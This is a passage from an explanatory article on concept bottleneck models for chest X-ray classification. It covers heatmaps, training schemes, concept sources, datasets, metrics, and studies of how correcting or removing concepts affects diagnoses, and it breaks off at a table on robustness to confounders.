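# Concept bottleneck models for chest X-ray classification: accuracy, concept correction and concept removal

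## How a concept bottleneck model classifies a chest X-ray

A concept bottleneck model classifies an image in two steps. It first scores the image on a list of findings that a person can understand, called concepts, and then computes the class from those scores alone. For a chest X-ray, the concepts might include "consolidation" (lung filled with fluid or pus, which shows up white) and "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung), and the class might be pneumonia. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), though they called the idea a classic one and cited versions from 2009 that recognized faces and animals.

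Concept bottleneck models appeal to doctors because they can read the concept scores, overrule one and see the diagnosis change. To test whether this helps, researchers measure how much accuracy a model loses by classifying through concepts, correct wrong concepts to see whether wrong diagnoses become correct, and remove concepts to find out which ones the model depends on. In *Towards Interpretable Radiology Report Generation via Concept Bottlenecks using a Multi-Agentic RAG*, Alam, Srivastav and colleagues (2024) ran all three tests on one model, which classifies chest X-rays as COVID-19, other pneumonia or normal.

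### What a heatmap leaves out

An ordinary chest X-ray classifier takes in the pixels of a radiograph and returns a number between 0 and 1 for each diagnosis. Its developers pick a threshold, and any diagnosis that scores above it counts as positive. The classifier computes each score using millions of learned weights that have no named meaning, which is why it is called a black box. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, a review by Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues (2026), reports that such networks have outperformed radiologists on some findings. Hospitals have adopted them slowly, partly because their reasoning is opaque, according to the review.

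The usual remedy is a heatmap, also called a saliency map: a colored overlay that marks the regions that mattered most to the prediction. *CheXNet* (2017), the paper in which Rajpurkar and colleagues presented a well-known pneumonia detector, gives a simple recipe. The last convolutional layer of the network produces a set of feature maps f₁, f₂ and so on, each a coarse grid recording where in the image some learned pattern occurs. The classifier holds a weight wₖ for each pattern. The heatmap for pneumonia is the weighted sum

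M = Σₖ wₖ fₖ,

stretched to the size of the radiograph. For networks that average each feature map into a single number before classifying, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, point out that such a map is an exact rearrangement of the class score. It spreads the score over positions in the image.

A heatmap shows a clinician where the score came from, but it doesn't identify the pattern the model detected there. A highlighted area over the base of the right lung could reflect consolidation, an effusion, a collapsed lobe, or a drainage tube that happened to accompany the disease in the training images. Some evidence, such as lungs that look clear everywhere, has no specific location to highlight. Cynthia Rudin made a more general criticism in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes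 Decisions* (2018), arguing that a saliency map can show which part of an image a classifier ignores, but not how it uses the rest. Clinicians seem to notice this limitation. In the user study *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging*, 26 medical experts judged two kinds of visual explanation. Most preferred heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method related to the one used in CheXNet, but they asked for more detail on why the system had marked certain areas as significant.

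Grad-CAM maps are also an unreliable guide to where a finding is. Chapagai and colleagues compared them with radiologists on 520 findings from Stanford Hospital. With the better of two networks, the hottest point of the map fell inside the reference outline for 57.5% of findings, against 88.8% for radiologists who marked the most representative point. Measuring how strongly a map concentrated on the chest barely improved error detection over using the classifier's confidence alone. A well-placed map can also accompany a wrong answer. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that drafts radiology reports, compares this to a human reader who looks at the right spot and draws the wrong conclusion.

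*Beyond Heatmaps* (Hossain, Amirli and colleagues, 2026) contrasts concept bottleneck models with heatmaps. A heatmap shows where in the X-ray the evidence for a prediction lies, while a concept bottleneck model shows which concepts are present and to what degree. The paper also notes that a standard concept bottleneck model gives each concept a single score for the whole image, so it doesn't show where the concept appears.

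### Two stages and no way around

The model classifies an image x in two stages. The first stage, the concept predictor g, turns the image into a list of concept scores c = g(x), usually one number between 0 and 1 for each concept. The second stage, the label head f, turns the scores into a diagnosis y = f(c), so the whole model is f(g(x)). The scores are called a bottleneck because the label head receives no other information about the image.

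A concept bottleneck model must compute the diagnosis from the predicted concepts alone. Many networks instead predict concepts and diagnosis side by side from shared internal features. Their concept outputs may be excellent, but Koh and colleagues observe that editing a concept in such a network does not change the diagnosis, because the diagnosis does not depend on that output. A hybrid that feeds the label head both the concepts and a direct signal from the image has a milder form of this problem. If a user switches "consolidation" off, the direct signal may still carry information about it.

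The label head is often a single linear layer. For one diagnosis it computes a logit

z = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ (plus, in many models, a constant),

and converts it to a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so that a logit of 0 corresponds to 0.5. Each product wⱼcⱼ is the contribution of concept j, the amount it adds to or subtracts from the logit. The formula has the same shape as the heatmap's, a weighted sum, except that here every term has a name. With several classes the head keeps a separate row of weights for each, and the class with the highest logit wins.

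The head does not have to be linear. Koh and colleagues used a small three-layer network for their knee X-rays, which has no fixed weight showing how much each concept contributes. Even a linear head does not make the whole model transparent. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, distinguish models that are transparent by design from black boxes that are explained afterwards. A concept bottleneck model with a linear head falls between the two, because anyone can check the step from concepts to diagnosis with a calculator, but the step from pixels to concepts is still a deep network.

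### Three ways to train the two parts

In the original setting, every training image is labeled with its true diagnosis and the true value of each concept. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using these labels.

In independent training, the concept predictor learns to reproduce the concept labels from the images, and the label head separately learns to predict the diagnosis from the true concept labels. The head receives predicted scores only at test time. Sequential training fits the concept predictor first and then trains the head on the predictor's outputs, so the head can adapt to the predictor's errors. For example, if the predictor is bad at spotting air bronchograms (dark, air-filled airways that stand out against whitened lung), the head can learn to give that concept little weight.

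Joint training fits both parts at once by minimizing a single loss,

Σᵢ [ diagnosis loss( f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ ) + λ Σⱼ concept loss( gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ ) ],

where i runs over the training images, j runs over the concepts, and cᵢⱼ is the true value of concept j in image i. The number λ sets the price of getting a concept wrong. As λ shrinks toward 0 the concept labels stop mattering and the model becomes a black box with a narrow layer in it; as λ grows without limit, joint training approaches the sequential kind. Koh and colleagues settled on λ = 1 for knee X-rays and λ = 0.01 for a bird-recognition task, choosing in each case the model with the best task accuracy among those that still predicted concepts well.

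The choice of training method matters most when people edit the concept scores. A head trained on true labels has learned from the same 0s and 1s that a person would enter as corrections, whereas a head trained on a predictor's outputs has learned from values such as 0.2 and 0.7, so an exact 0 or 1 may be unlike its training inputs. Joint training with a small λ adds the risk of leakage, in which a score labeled "consolidation" also carries information about the diagnosis that is unrelated to consolidation.

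Many recent models start from a pretrained image network. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), for example, a frozen backbone turns the image into a feature vector, and a trained layer g maps the features to concepts. A sparse linear classifier f, with most of its weights at zero, then maps the concepts to a class.

### Where the concepts come from

A concept bottleneck model needs a list of concepts, and the training schemes above also need the value of each concept on each training image. The most direct source is an expert. In the knee dataset of Koh and colleagues, radiologists had graded ten features, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, that doctors also use to define the severity grade the model predicts. Few chest X-ray datasets have similar expert labels. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray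 Interpretation* (2026) cites the shortage of large datasets with true concept labels as a frequent constraint on these models.

Radiology reports are a cheaper source of concept labels. A radiologist has already described the image in phrases such as "no effusion" or "patchy opacity in the left base", and software can find these phrases, account for negation and hedging, and turn them into labels. The labels contain the software's errors and miss any findings the radiologist didn't mention.

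The easiest source of concepts is a language model. Alam and colleagues asked GPT-4 for 20 descriptors of each disease category. These descriptors come without scores, so methods of this type compute the scores by comparing image and text. A vision-language model, which learns from images paired with text, can represent a radiograph as vectors of numbers, and an encoder does the same for each phrase. The closer the image and phrase vectors are, the higher the concept score. Alam and colleagues measured closeness at many positions in the image, kept the highest value for each concept, and rescaled the results to between 0 and 1.

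Each score from this procedure measures similarity and may not be a good estimate of whether the finding is present. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), a study of breast masses, breast calcifications and lung nodules, found that vision-language models without further training could not reliably predict fine-grained tumor concepts. Its method did better by combining expert labels for up to a fifth of the images with clinical knowledge of how often each concept accompanies each diagnosis.

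The source of the concepts also affects how easily an experimenter can correct a concept score later. Expert labels, and to a lesser degree reports, record the right value of a concept for a particular patient. GPT-4's list contains only the concepts, so an experimenter who uses it must get the right values from somewhere else.

### The image collections

Four collections supply most of the chest X-rays, including MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and NIH-CXR. MIMIC-CXR holds 377,110 radiographs and 227,835 full-text reports from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and is the natural choice for extracting concepts from reports. CheXpert has 224,316 radiographs of 65,240 patients from Stanford Hospital, with 14 findings that software marked as positive, negative or uncertain based on the reports. NIH-CXR (in full, NIH ChestX-ray14) has 112,120 frontal radiographs of 30,805 patients, with 14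 disease labels also extracted from reports by software. Matsuo and colleagues, who give these figures, warn that the automatic labels in NIH-CXR are noisy enough to impair models trained on them.

Researchers at Qatar University and Tampere University assembled the COVID-QU dataset from many public sources, discarding duplicates and very poor images, as described in *COVID-19 Infection Localization and Severity Grading from Chest X-ray Images* (2021). The version in common use has 33,920 radiographs: 11,956 of COVID-19, 11,263 of other viral or bacterial pneumonia, and 10,701 normal. According to *Robust and Interpretable COVID-19 Diagnosis on Chest X-ray Images using Adversarial Training* (2023), the images came from ten databases, and the compilers set aside 6,788 for testing.

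Combining images from different sources can introduce confounders, features that go with a diagnosis in the data without being signs of the disease. If most COVID-19 images in a collection come from one group of hospitals and most normal images from another, a model can score well by recognizing the scanner. Matsuo and colleagues cite a systematic review that found that this kind of mixing is common in COVID-19 X-ray datasets and probably inflates performance estimates.

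### Accuracy, F1 and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of images that a classifier gets right. It is an acceptable measure on COVID-QU, where the classes are close to equal in size and a model that labeled every image "COVID-19" would score 35%. It is very misleading for rare findings. In the NIH test set of Chapagai and colleagues, 276 of the 21,834 radiographs are labeled pneumonia, so a model that never predicts pneumonia is 98.7% accurate for that label.

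F1 ignores the easy negatives. It combines precision, the share of positive calls that are right, with recall (or sensitivity), the share of true cases that the classifier finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a classifier finds 138 of the 276 pneumonias and raises 414 false alarms. Its precision is 0.25, its recall 0.5 and its F1 0.33. The program that never reports pneumonia has an F1 of 0 but a higher accuracy, 98.7% compared with 97.5%. When there are several classes, researchers commonly compute F1 for each class and average the scores.

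Both measures depend on the threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. AUROC can therefore stay high even when the threshold no longer works. When Chapagai and colleagues took a network from the NIH hospital to Stanford and kept the old threshold, its sensitivity for edema (fluid in the lung tissue) fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, which means it detected only one of the 121 cases. Its AUROC for edema stayed above 0.82 because it still ranked the patients well, even though nearly all those with edema now scored below the threshold.

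### Correcting and removing concepts, worked by hand

An intervention is any change to the concept scores after which the label head runs again. The image and the patient stay the same. Koh and colleagues say that they study a score's effect within the model and do not claim that the finding causes the disease. A symptom that only accompanies an illness can still be a good concept.

This invented example uses a linear head for pneumonia with four concepts and no constant term. Two concepts count toward pneumonia, and the other two, clear lung fields and sharp costophrenic angles, count against it. The costophrenic angles are the corners between the ribs and diaphragm, which fluid tends to blunt. Both patients below have pneumonia. With a threshold of 0.5, the model misses the first and detects the second.

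| Concept | Weight | Missed case: score | Missed case: contribution | Detected case: score | Detected case: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.9 | 2.70 |
| Air bronchograms | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| Clear lung fields | −2.0 | 0.7 | −1.40 | 0.1 | −0.20 |
| Sharp costophrenic angles | −0.5 | 0.8 | −0.40 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| **Logit** | | | **−0.75** | | **3.15** |
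| **Probability of pneumonia** | | | **0.32** | | **0.96** |

A correction replaces a wrong concept score with the right value. In the missed case, a radiologist sees a white patch and changes the score for "clear lung fields" from 0.7 to 0. This removes the contribution of −1.40, raising the logit to 0.65 and the probability to 0.66, which reverses the diagnosis. If she also sets consolidation to 1, the logit reaches 3.05 and the probability 0.95. Experiments usually take the right value from stored labels rather than from a radiologist, which is called an oracle correction. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the results of their own bird experiments are optimistic because they assume experts who make no mistakes.

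Correcting consolidation alone would have raised the probability to 0.84, more than correcting "clear lung fields" alone. A rule that starts with the most influential concept would still correct "clear lung fields" first, because its contribution is the largest in absolute size. A contribution is the weight times the score, whereas the gain from a correction is the weight times the error in the score. A concept that the model wrongly scores near zero therefore contributes little but may be the best one to correct. Ranking by signed value instead would put consolidation first in the missed case and "clear lung fields" last.

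Removal deletes a concept's contribution, usually by setting its score to zero, to measure how much the output changes. In the detected case, removing consolidation lowers the logit by 2.70 and the probability from 0.96 to 0.61. Removing "clear lung fields" takes away a little evidence against pneumonia and raises the probability to 0.97. With a linear head, the logit changes by exactly the contribution removed, so larger contributions necessarily change it more. An experiment can show how many diagnoses change as a result, and accuracy is affected only by cases that cross the threshold. Removing consolidation alone doesn't change this patient's diagnosis, but removing air bronchograms as well lowers the probability to 0.39, and the case then counts as an error.

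With three classes, as in COVID-QU, setting a concept's score to zero removes its contribution from all three logits. The predicted class changes only if the concept contributed more to one logit than to another. A concept with a large weight for both COVID-19 and other pneumonia may contribute heavily to both logits without helping to distinguish the two classes.

Correcting a concept to "absent" and removing it both involve setting its score to zero and rerunning the head, but the reasons differ. The radiologist who zeroed "clear lung fields" in the missed case judged that the patient's lungs were not clear, and she could have been wrong. An experimenter removes the same concept to learn what the output depends on, which requires no label or judgment about the lungs. A correction can also raise a score to 1, as with consolidation, whereas removal always sets it to zero.

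Deleting a concept's contribution is the same as marking the concept absent only where zero means "absent". Some label heads take concept logits instead of scores between 0 and 1. Setting a logit to zero would still delete the concept's contribution, but it would give the finding a probability of one half. To mark a concept absent in such a model, Koh and colleagues set its logit to the 5th percentile of the values seen in training, and to mark it present they used the 95th.

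## Early tests of correcting concepts, from knee X-rays onward

Koh and colleagues ran the first systematic test of correcting concepts. They trained models to grade osteoarthritis, a wearing down of the joint, from 36,369 knee X-rays of 4,172 patients. The models predicted the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, which radiologists assign on a scale from 0 to 4. They merged the two lowest grades, which left a scale from 0 to 3. They used ten of the 18 recorded findings as concepts and dropped the rarer ones, such as cysts, because the training data had too few positive examples.

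### Knees and birds

Koh and colleagues treated the knee grade as a number and measured the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. They also trained models to identify bird species in CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, using 112 concepts such as wing color and beak shape. Much of the later work on correction also uses CUB. Before any correction, the errors were as follows.

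| Model | Knee grade (RMSE) | Bird species (share wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent training | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential training | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint training | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Black-box classifier | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on knee X-rays, and a sequential model trained on a quarter of the data did about as well as the black box trained on all of it. The black box was still more accurate on bird images.

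To correct a knee concept, Koh and colleagues replaced the predicted value with the value a radiologist had recorded. They corrected concepts in the same order for every patient, ranked by how much correcting each one alone improved the predicted grade on a separate validation set. Correcting only the top two concepts lowered the RMSE from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

How much correction helped depended on how the model was trained. The independent model was slightly worse than the other two without correction but the best of the three once all ten concepts were set to their true values, which fits with its label head having been trained on true values. A joint model with λ = 0.01, which gave concept accuracy very little weight, did slightly worse after correction than before. For birds, Koh and colleagues also trained a joint model whose head took probabilities instead of logits. It started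 with a higher error (22.4% instead of 19.9%) but improved more with correction. A model's accuracy before correction is therefore a poor guide to its "intervenability", their word for how well it responds to interventions.

In the knee X-ray models, correcting concepts also helped less when the head was a single linear layer instead of three layers, although both versions were about equally accurate before correction. Koh and colleagues could not explain this. The difference matters for chest X-ray models because many of them have linear heads.

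The knee data is unusually favorable to correction for two reasons. First, the findings help define the grade, so a model that receives their true values has most of the information it needs to predict it. Second, the original study recorded bone spurs and hardened bone only for patients who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some point, and Koh and colleagues filled in zeros for everyone else. For those other patients, the "true" values of eight of the ten concepts follow from the grade itself, so an oracle correction gives the model some information about the grade it is meant to predict. Chest diagnoses often aren't defined by X-ray findings. For example, a laboratory test confirms COVID-19, so even perfect concept scores might not be enough to diagnose it.

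### Which concept to correct first

A radiologist who has to check every concept might as well make the diagnosis unaided, so the order in which concepts are corrected matters. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) compared several rules for choosing that order in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*. The table applies four of these rules to the invented patient from the example above, whose pneumonia the model missed.

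| Rule | What comes first | First choice for the missed pneumonia | Passes through the label head with 112 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any concept | Any of the four | 1 |
| Most uncertain | The score closest to 0.5 | Air bronchograms (0.3) or clear lung fields (0.7), a tie | 1 |
| Largest contribution | The largest weight times score, ignoring sign | Clear lung fields | 3 |
| Largest expected change | The concept whose true value should move the diagnosis most | Consolidation | 226 |

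The last rule takes the most computation. For each concept, the program runs the label head once with the score at 0 and once with it at 1. It measures how far each run moves the class probabilities from their current values, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It then averages the two distances, D₀ and D₁, using the concept score c as the probability that the finding is present:

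expected change = (1 − c) D₀ + c D₁.

For consolidation, which the model scored 0.2, this gives 0.8 × 0.033 + 0.2 × 0.575 = 0.14. For clear lung fields it gives 0.3 × 0.237 + 0.7 × 0.033 = 0.09. This rule therefore starts with consolidation, the most useful correction, which the contribution rule misses. But it can also miss useful corrections. If the model had been confidently wrong, with a consolidation score near 0, the large distance D₁ would have had almost no weight.

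On bird images, Shin and colleagues had to correct 43 concepts in random order to halve the error, but only 12 when they started with the most uncertain ones. On SkinCon, a set of skin disease images with expert-labeled concepts, the expected-change rule did best, though its lead over random order was smaller. Correcting the largest concept errors first worked very well on every dataset, but that rule is unusable in practice because it requires knowing the concepts' true values beforehand.

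The contribution rule is the closest to how Alam and colleagues corrected influential concepts on misclassified COVID-19 and pneumonia images, but it was less dependable than the uncertainty rule. When Shin and colleagues corrected related bird concepts together, such as all the wing colors, choosing groups by average contribution was no better than choosing at random. Starting with the most uncertain groups still helped, halving the error after 7 of the 28 groups instead of 11.

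Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, combined uncertainty and influence. Their program asks a person for one concept at a time, choosing the concept with the highest value of

α × uncertainty + β × influence on the predicted class − γ × cost of asking,

and recalculates after each answer. They tuned the three weights on validation data. The cost term suits chest X-rays, where almost anyone can spot a pacemaker but some findings need a radiologist. After consulting experts, they set costs of 1, 3 and 10 for easy, moderate and hard concepts.

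They tested this on CheXpert, the Stanford collection, using a model that predicted the label "No Finding" from the other 13 labels. The test set had 22,342 radiographs. The adaptive rule beat both random order and a fixed order tuned on validation data, but the paper shows the CheXpert results only as curves. Its summary figures also conflict, with the abstract giving gains of 5–10% after five questions across the three datasets and the results section giving 20–25%. The task is also easy to correct because "No Finding" means little more than the absence of the other findings, so the true concepts nearly determine the answer. Telling COVID-19 from another pneumonia would be a harder test.

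### Updating the other concepts

In all these experiments, correcting one concept leaves the other scores unchanged, which wastes information. For example, when a radiologist confirms a pleural effusion, sharp costophrenic angles become less likely, but the model keeps its old score for them until someone corrects that score too.

Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, added a small network that makes such updates. After each correction, the network takes in the full list of scores, including the corrected ones, and outputs a new list. The program keeps the person's values and accepts the network's values for everything else:

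- new score of concept i = the person's value, if the person has corrected i;
- new score of concept i = the network's output for i, otherwise.

The updated scores go to the label head and also determine which concept is now the most uncertain and should come next. Singhi and colleagues trained the network by simulating corrections on labeled images and penalizing the difference between its output and the true concepts. This needs no labels beyond those a standard concept bottleneck model uses, and the original model can stay frozen.

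On birds, accuracy reached 93.9%, the same as with every concept corrected, after about 16 corrections instead of about 24. On a collection of animal photographs, accuracy reached 98% after 12 corrections instead of 19. On celebrity faces, accuracy stayed below 38% even with every concept corrected, which suggests that the eight concepts held too little information about the classes. Singhi and colleagues tested no medical images. Realignment could pose a particular risk there because it fills in whatever usually accompanies a finding, so it might overwrite a correct score for a patient with an unusual combination of findings.

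Correcting one concept without updating related ones can also make a model's predictions worse. *TRACE* (2026) presents a model that classifies how glioblastoma, a brain cancer, responds to treatment. Some of its concepts are tumor measurements, others are percentage changes calculated from them, and others record whether a change passes a threshold. If someone corrects a measurement but not the percentage that depends on it, the two contradict each other. When the researchers corrected more than two randomly chosen concepts, the model's F1 fell below its value with no corrections.

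### When the right value makes the diagnosis worse

Correcting concepts to their true values can lower accuracy for several reasons, including contradictory concepts. On skin images, Shin and colleagues found that correction raised the error of sequentially and jointly trained models, whichever rule they used to pick concepts. They suspected that there were too few concepts to determine the diagnosis and that the concept scores had made up for this by carrying extra information, a problem known as leakage. Replacing a score with 0 or 1 would erase that information.

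Correcting every concept reduced the error to zero on birds but left it at around 29% on skin images. Shin and colleagues, like Koh and colleagues, gave all birds of a species the same concept values, so the full list of true values practically identifies the species. Patients with the same disease differ in their findings, so the bird results probably overstate what correction would do for chest X-rays.

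Another problem is how to correct concepts for features that the image doesn't show. In bird photographs, researchers often set the concepts for a hidden wing to zero. When Shin and colleagues did this to photographs in which the model had already scored every concept correctly, the error rose to more than seven times its starting value. The same problem arises when a chest radiograph cuts off the costophrenic angles, because marking them "not sharp" would be a guess.

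Correcting concepts can introduce new errors even when it fixes more than it introduces. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) raised the scores of the concepts labeled as present in each bird photograph, which fixed 60.67% of the errors but spoiled 9.92% of the correct predictions. Because the model had been right far more often than wrong, these percentages amount to about 830 repaired predictions and 440 new errors. A test that corrects only misclassified images would miss the new errors.

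Bunnell, Glaser and colleagues (2024), in *Learning a Clinically-Relevant Concept Bottleneck for Lesion Detection in Breast Ultrasound*, found that whether a correction helps can depend on its size. Their model finds lesions in breast ultrasound images and estimates cancer risk from five concepts: shape, orientation, margin, echo pattern and posterior features (how the tissue behind the lesion looks). The data came from 994 women, and a tumor registry supplied the cancer diagnoses. When a concept score fell on the wrong side of 0.5, the researchers tried a minimal correction, which gave the right answer a probability of 0.51, and a maximal correction, which gave it a probability of 0.99.

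| Label head | AUROC, no correction | AUROC, minimal correction | AUROC, maximal correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.863 | 0.885 | 0.839 |
| Nonlinear | 0.865 | 0.875 | 0.823 |
| Nonlinear, with one extra unnamed input | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.851 |

A black-box classifier on the same images scored 0.850. The 95% confidence intervals for the linear head's three results overlap, so the sizes of the gain and loss are uncertain. Still, maximal correction made all three heads worse. The abstract gives 0.876 as the starting AUROC, but in the results table that is the black box's score under a stricter test of whether it had located the lesion.

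Bunnell and colleagues think the drop comes from how the label head was trained. It had learned from the concept predictor's own intermediate scores, so a value of 0.99 was outside the range it had learned from. The arithmetic supports this explanation. In a head that takes logits, a probability of 0.51 becomes a logit of 0.04, and 0.99 becomes 4.6. The minimal correction therefore nearly removes the mistaken contribution, while the maximal one replaces it with a large opposite one.

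Mixing corrected and uncorrected scores may also have hurt the ranking of patients. The researchers corrected a concept only if its score was on the wrong side of 0.5. A benign lesion whose one suspicious feature was corrected to 0.99 could then rank above a cancer whose score for the same feature stayed at 0.7. That would lower the AUROC even though every correction was accurate.

Full-sized corrections can work well, although they sometimes make predictions worse. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) separated the choice of which concept to correct from the choice of its new value, and found that the "hard" way of setting values usually gave the best or nearly the best final accuracy.

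*Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, the August 2026 study of breast and lung lesions, tested concept correction on models that had concept labels for only 10% of the training patients. The researchers replaced every concept prediction on the wrong side of the threshold with its true label, 0 or 1, and reran the same linear head. AUROC rose from 0.825 to 0.836 for breast masses, from 0.767 to 0.801 for breast calcifications and from 0.764 to 0.903 for lung nodules.

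This head may have handled zeros and ones because of how its weights were set. The researchers chose each starting weight by comparing how often lesions are malignant when the concept is truly present and when it is truly absent, and training kept the weights near those values. Like the head of an independent model, this one was suited to true labels from the start.

The large gain for lung nodules is probably partly due to the labels. Radiologists had scored each nodule for malignancy and for features such as spiculation (spiky edges), and the study took both the diagnosis and most of the concepts from those scores. Correcting the concepts therefore gave the model the opinions of the same people who had supplied the diagnosis, much as it did with the knee grades. In the ultrasound study, where the diagnosis came from a cancer registry, the best gain was 0.022.

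### What the oracle knows

All these experiments use oracle corrections. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* acknowledges that its test assumes someone already knows which scores are wrong. Some oracles use even more information, such as the true diagnosis in *DDxBasis* (Huang, McKay and Durr, 2026), a November study of medical image classifiers. Its model has 144 concepts learned without human labels, so it has no recorded correct values to restore. For each image, the researchers instead found the concept whose evidence counted most against the true diagnosis and replaced that evidence with the average for images of the true class.

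On skin lesions, correcting the single worst concept raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) from 82.3% to 85.1%, and correcting the worst 24 raised it to 96.9%. On bone marrow cells, balanced accuracy rose from 83.9% to 85.6% with one correction and to 96.1% with 24. Huang and colleagues call these results an upper bound. No clinic could reach it, because a doctor who already knew the diagnosis would not need to correct the model. They also trained the model on NIH chest X-rays but did not test correction on them.

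Even experts disagree about the right value of a concept. A second radiologist read part of the ultrasound collection, and the two agreed well on the margin of a lesion (a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give) but poorly on posterior features (0.31), so a correction to posterior features depends heavily on who makes it. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) criticizes earlier work for assuming that people are always certain and correct, and reports that training on uncertain concept labels may help models handle uncertain corrections. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that models that gained more from right values also tended to lose more from wrong ones.

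Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) replaced the oracle with ordinary people in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* They ran two studies with a total of 705 participants, one on spotting fraudulent emails and one on telling two kinds of sparrow apart. Some participants could change any of six concepts and see the model's answer update. An oracle would have changed every wrong concept and none of the right ones. In the sparrow study, participants changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. In the email study, where concepts such as "time pressure" are more a matter of opinion, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones. In both studies, about a third of those who could change concepts never did.

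Participants classified sparrows more accurately when they changed at least one concept (88%) than when they changed none (79%), but changing concepts made no significant difference with emails. Part of the difference with sparrows may arise because people who bother to change concepts also look at the pictures more carefully. Bogani and colleagues did not test clinicians. A radiologist would recognize consolidation better than a layperson recognizes a striped breast, but would have less time for each image and more concepts to check.

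## Concepts written by GPT-4, tested against confounding by age, sex and hospital

The knee, bird and ultrasound models all learned from images with concept labels. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) did not use such labels in *Robust and Interpretable Medical Image Classifiers via Concept Bottleneck Models*. Instead, GPT-4 wrote the concepts and a vision-language model scored each image on them. Their main claim was that a model that classifies only through medical concepts is less likely to base its diagnosis on the patient's age or sex, or on the hospital that took the image.

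### From a disease name to a diagnosis

The researchers asked GPT-4 for concise radiology descriptors of each disease. For COVID-19, these included peripheral ground-glass opacities (hazy patches near the edges of the lungs) and a crazy-paving pattern (haze crossed by fine lines). For a normal X-ray, they included clear lung fields and sharp costophrenic angles. The final set had 12 concepts for the pneumonia task and 28 for some larger tasks.

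A few of these concepts describe things that a frontal radiograph cannot show. One effusion concept was "layering fluid on lateral decubitus films", which are separate X-rays taken with the patient lying on one side. The model still scored frontal images on this concept, which was among the most influential in the effusion examples that Yan and colleagues published.

The scores came from BioViL, a vision-language model for chest X-rays and their reports. BioViL turns each phrase i into a vector tᵢ and each patch p of the image into a vector vₚ. The program compares the two by cosine similarity,

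hᵢ(p) = (tᵢ · vₚ) / (‖tᵢ‖ ‖vₚ‖),

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. This gives one small heatmap per concept. Pooling then reduces each heatmap to a single number. Yan and colleagues mostly used the average over all P patches,

sᵢ = (1/P) Σₚ hᵢ(p),

and added the maximum only for the COVID-QU dataset, where it improved accuracy. After rescaling the scores to between 0 and 1, a linear head without a constant term computes a logit for each class k and converts the logits to probabilities:

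zₖ = Σᵢ wₖᵢ sᵢ,  pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σₘ exp(zₘ).

Only the weights wₖᵢ are fitted to the diagnosis labels. With 12 concepts and two classes, that makes 24 numbers.

Some algebra shows why this might resist confounding. Let uᵢ be the phrase vector tᵢ scaled to length 1, and let v̄ be the average of the patch vectors, each also scaled to length 1. Average pooling makes sᵢ = uᵢ · v̄, so before rescaling the logit is

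zₖ = Σᵢ wₖᵢ (uᵢ · v̄) = (Σᵢ wₖᵢ uᵢ) · v̄.

The model is therefore a linear classifier on averaged image features, except that its weight vector must be a linear combination of the phrase vectors. BioViL's vectors have 128 dimensions, and 28 phrases span at most 28 of them. If the difference between a young chest and an old one lies mostly in the other dimensions, the classifier can make little use of it. The design does not guarantee this, however. Hearts and lungs change with age, so a phrase such as "enlarged cardiac silhouette" may well carry some information about the patient's age.

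### Test sets that reverse the training association

To test robustness, Yan and colleagues built datasets in which the confounder predicts the diagnosis in training and misleads the model in testing.

- NIH-age: in training, all normal X-rays come from patients aged 16 or under and all abnormal ones from patients aged 70 or over. In testing, the old patients are normal and the young ones abnormal.
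- NIH-agemix: the test set is built in the same way, but 10% of the training images in each class break the rule.
- NIH-gender: men have atelectasis (a collapsed part of the lung) and women have effusions in training, and the reverse in testing.
- Covid-mix: the COVID-19 images come from open collections throughout. The other pneumonias come from a children's hospital in Guangzhou in training and from the NIH in testing.

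The comparison included two earlier types of concept model that also don't need concept labels for every training image. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model adds a concept layer to an already trained network. The version tested here also has a residual layer, which recovers predictive signal that the concepts miss (Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025, *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*). That signal may include the confounder. A label-free concept bottleneck model takes its concepts from GPT-3 and learns a projection from image features to concept scores, using a vision-language model's similarities as the target. To make the comparison fairer, Yan and colleagues replaced CLIP, the general-purpose encoder both models normally use, with BioViL.

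| Model (accuracy, %) | NIH-gender | NIH-age | NIH-agemix | Covid-mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained end to end | 21.7 | 3.3 | 13.8 | 51.7 |
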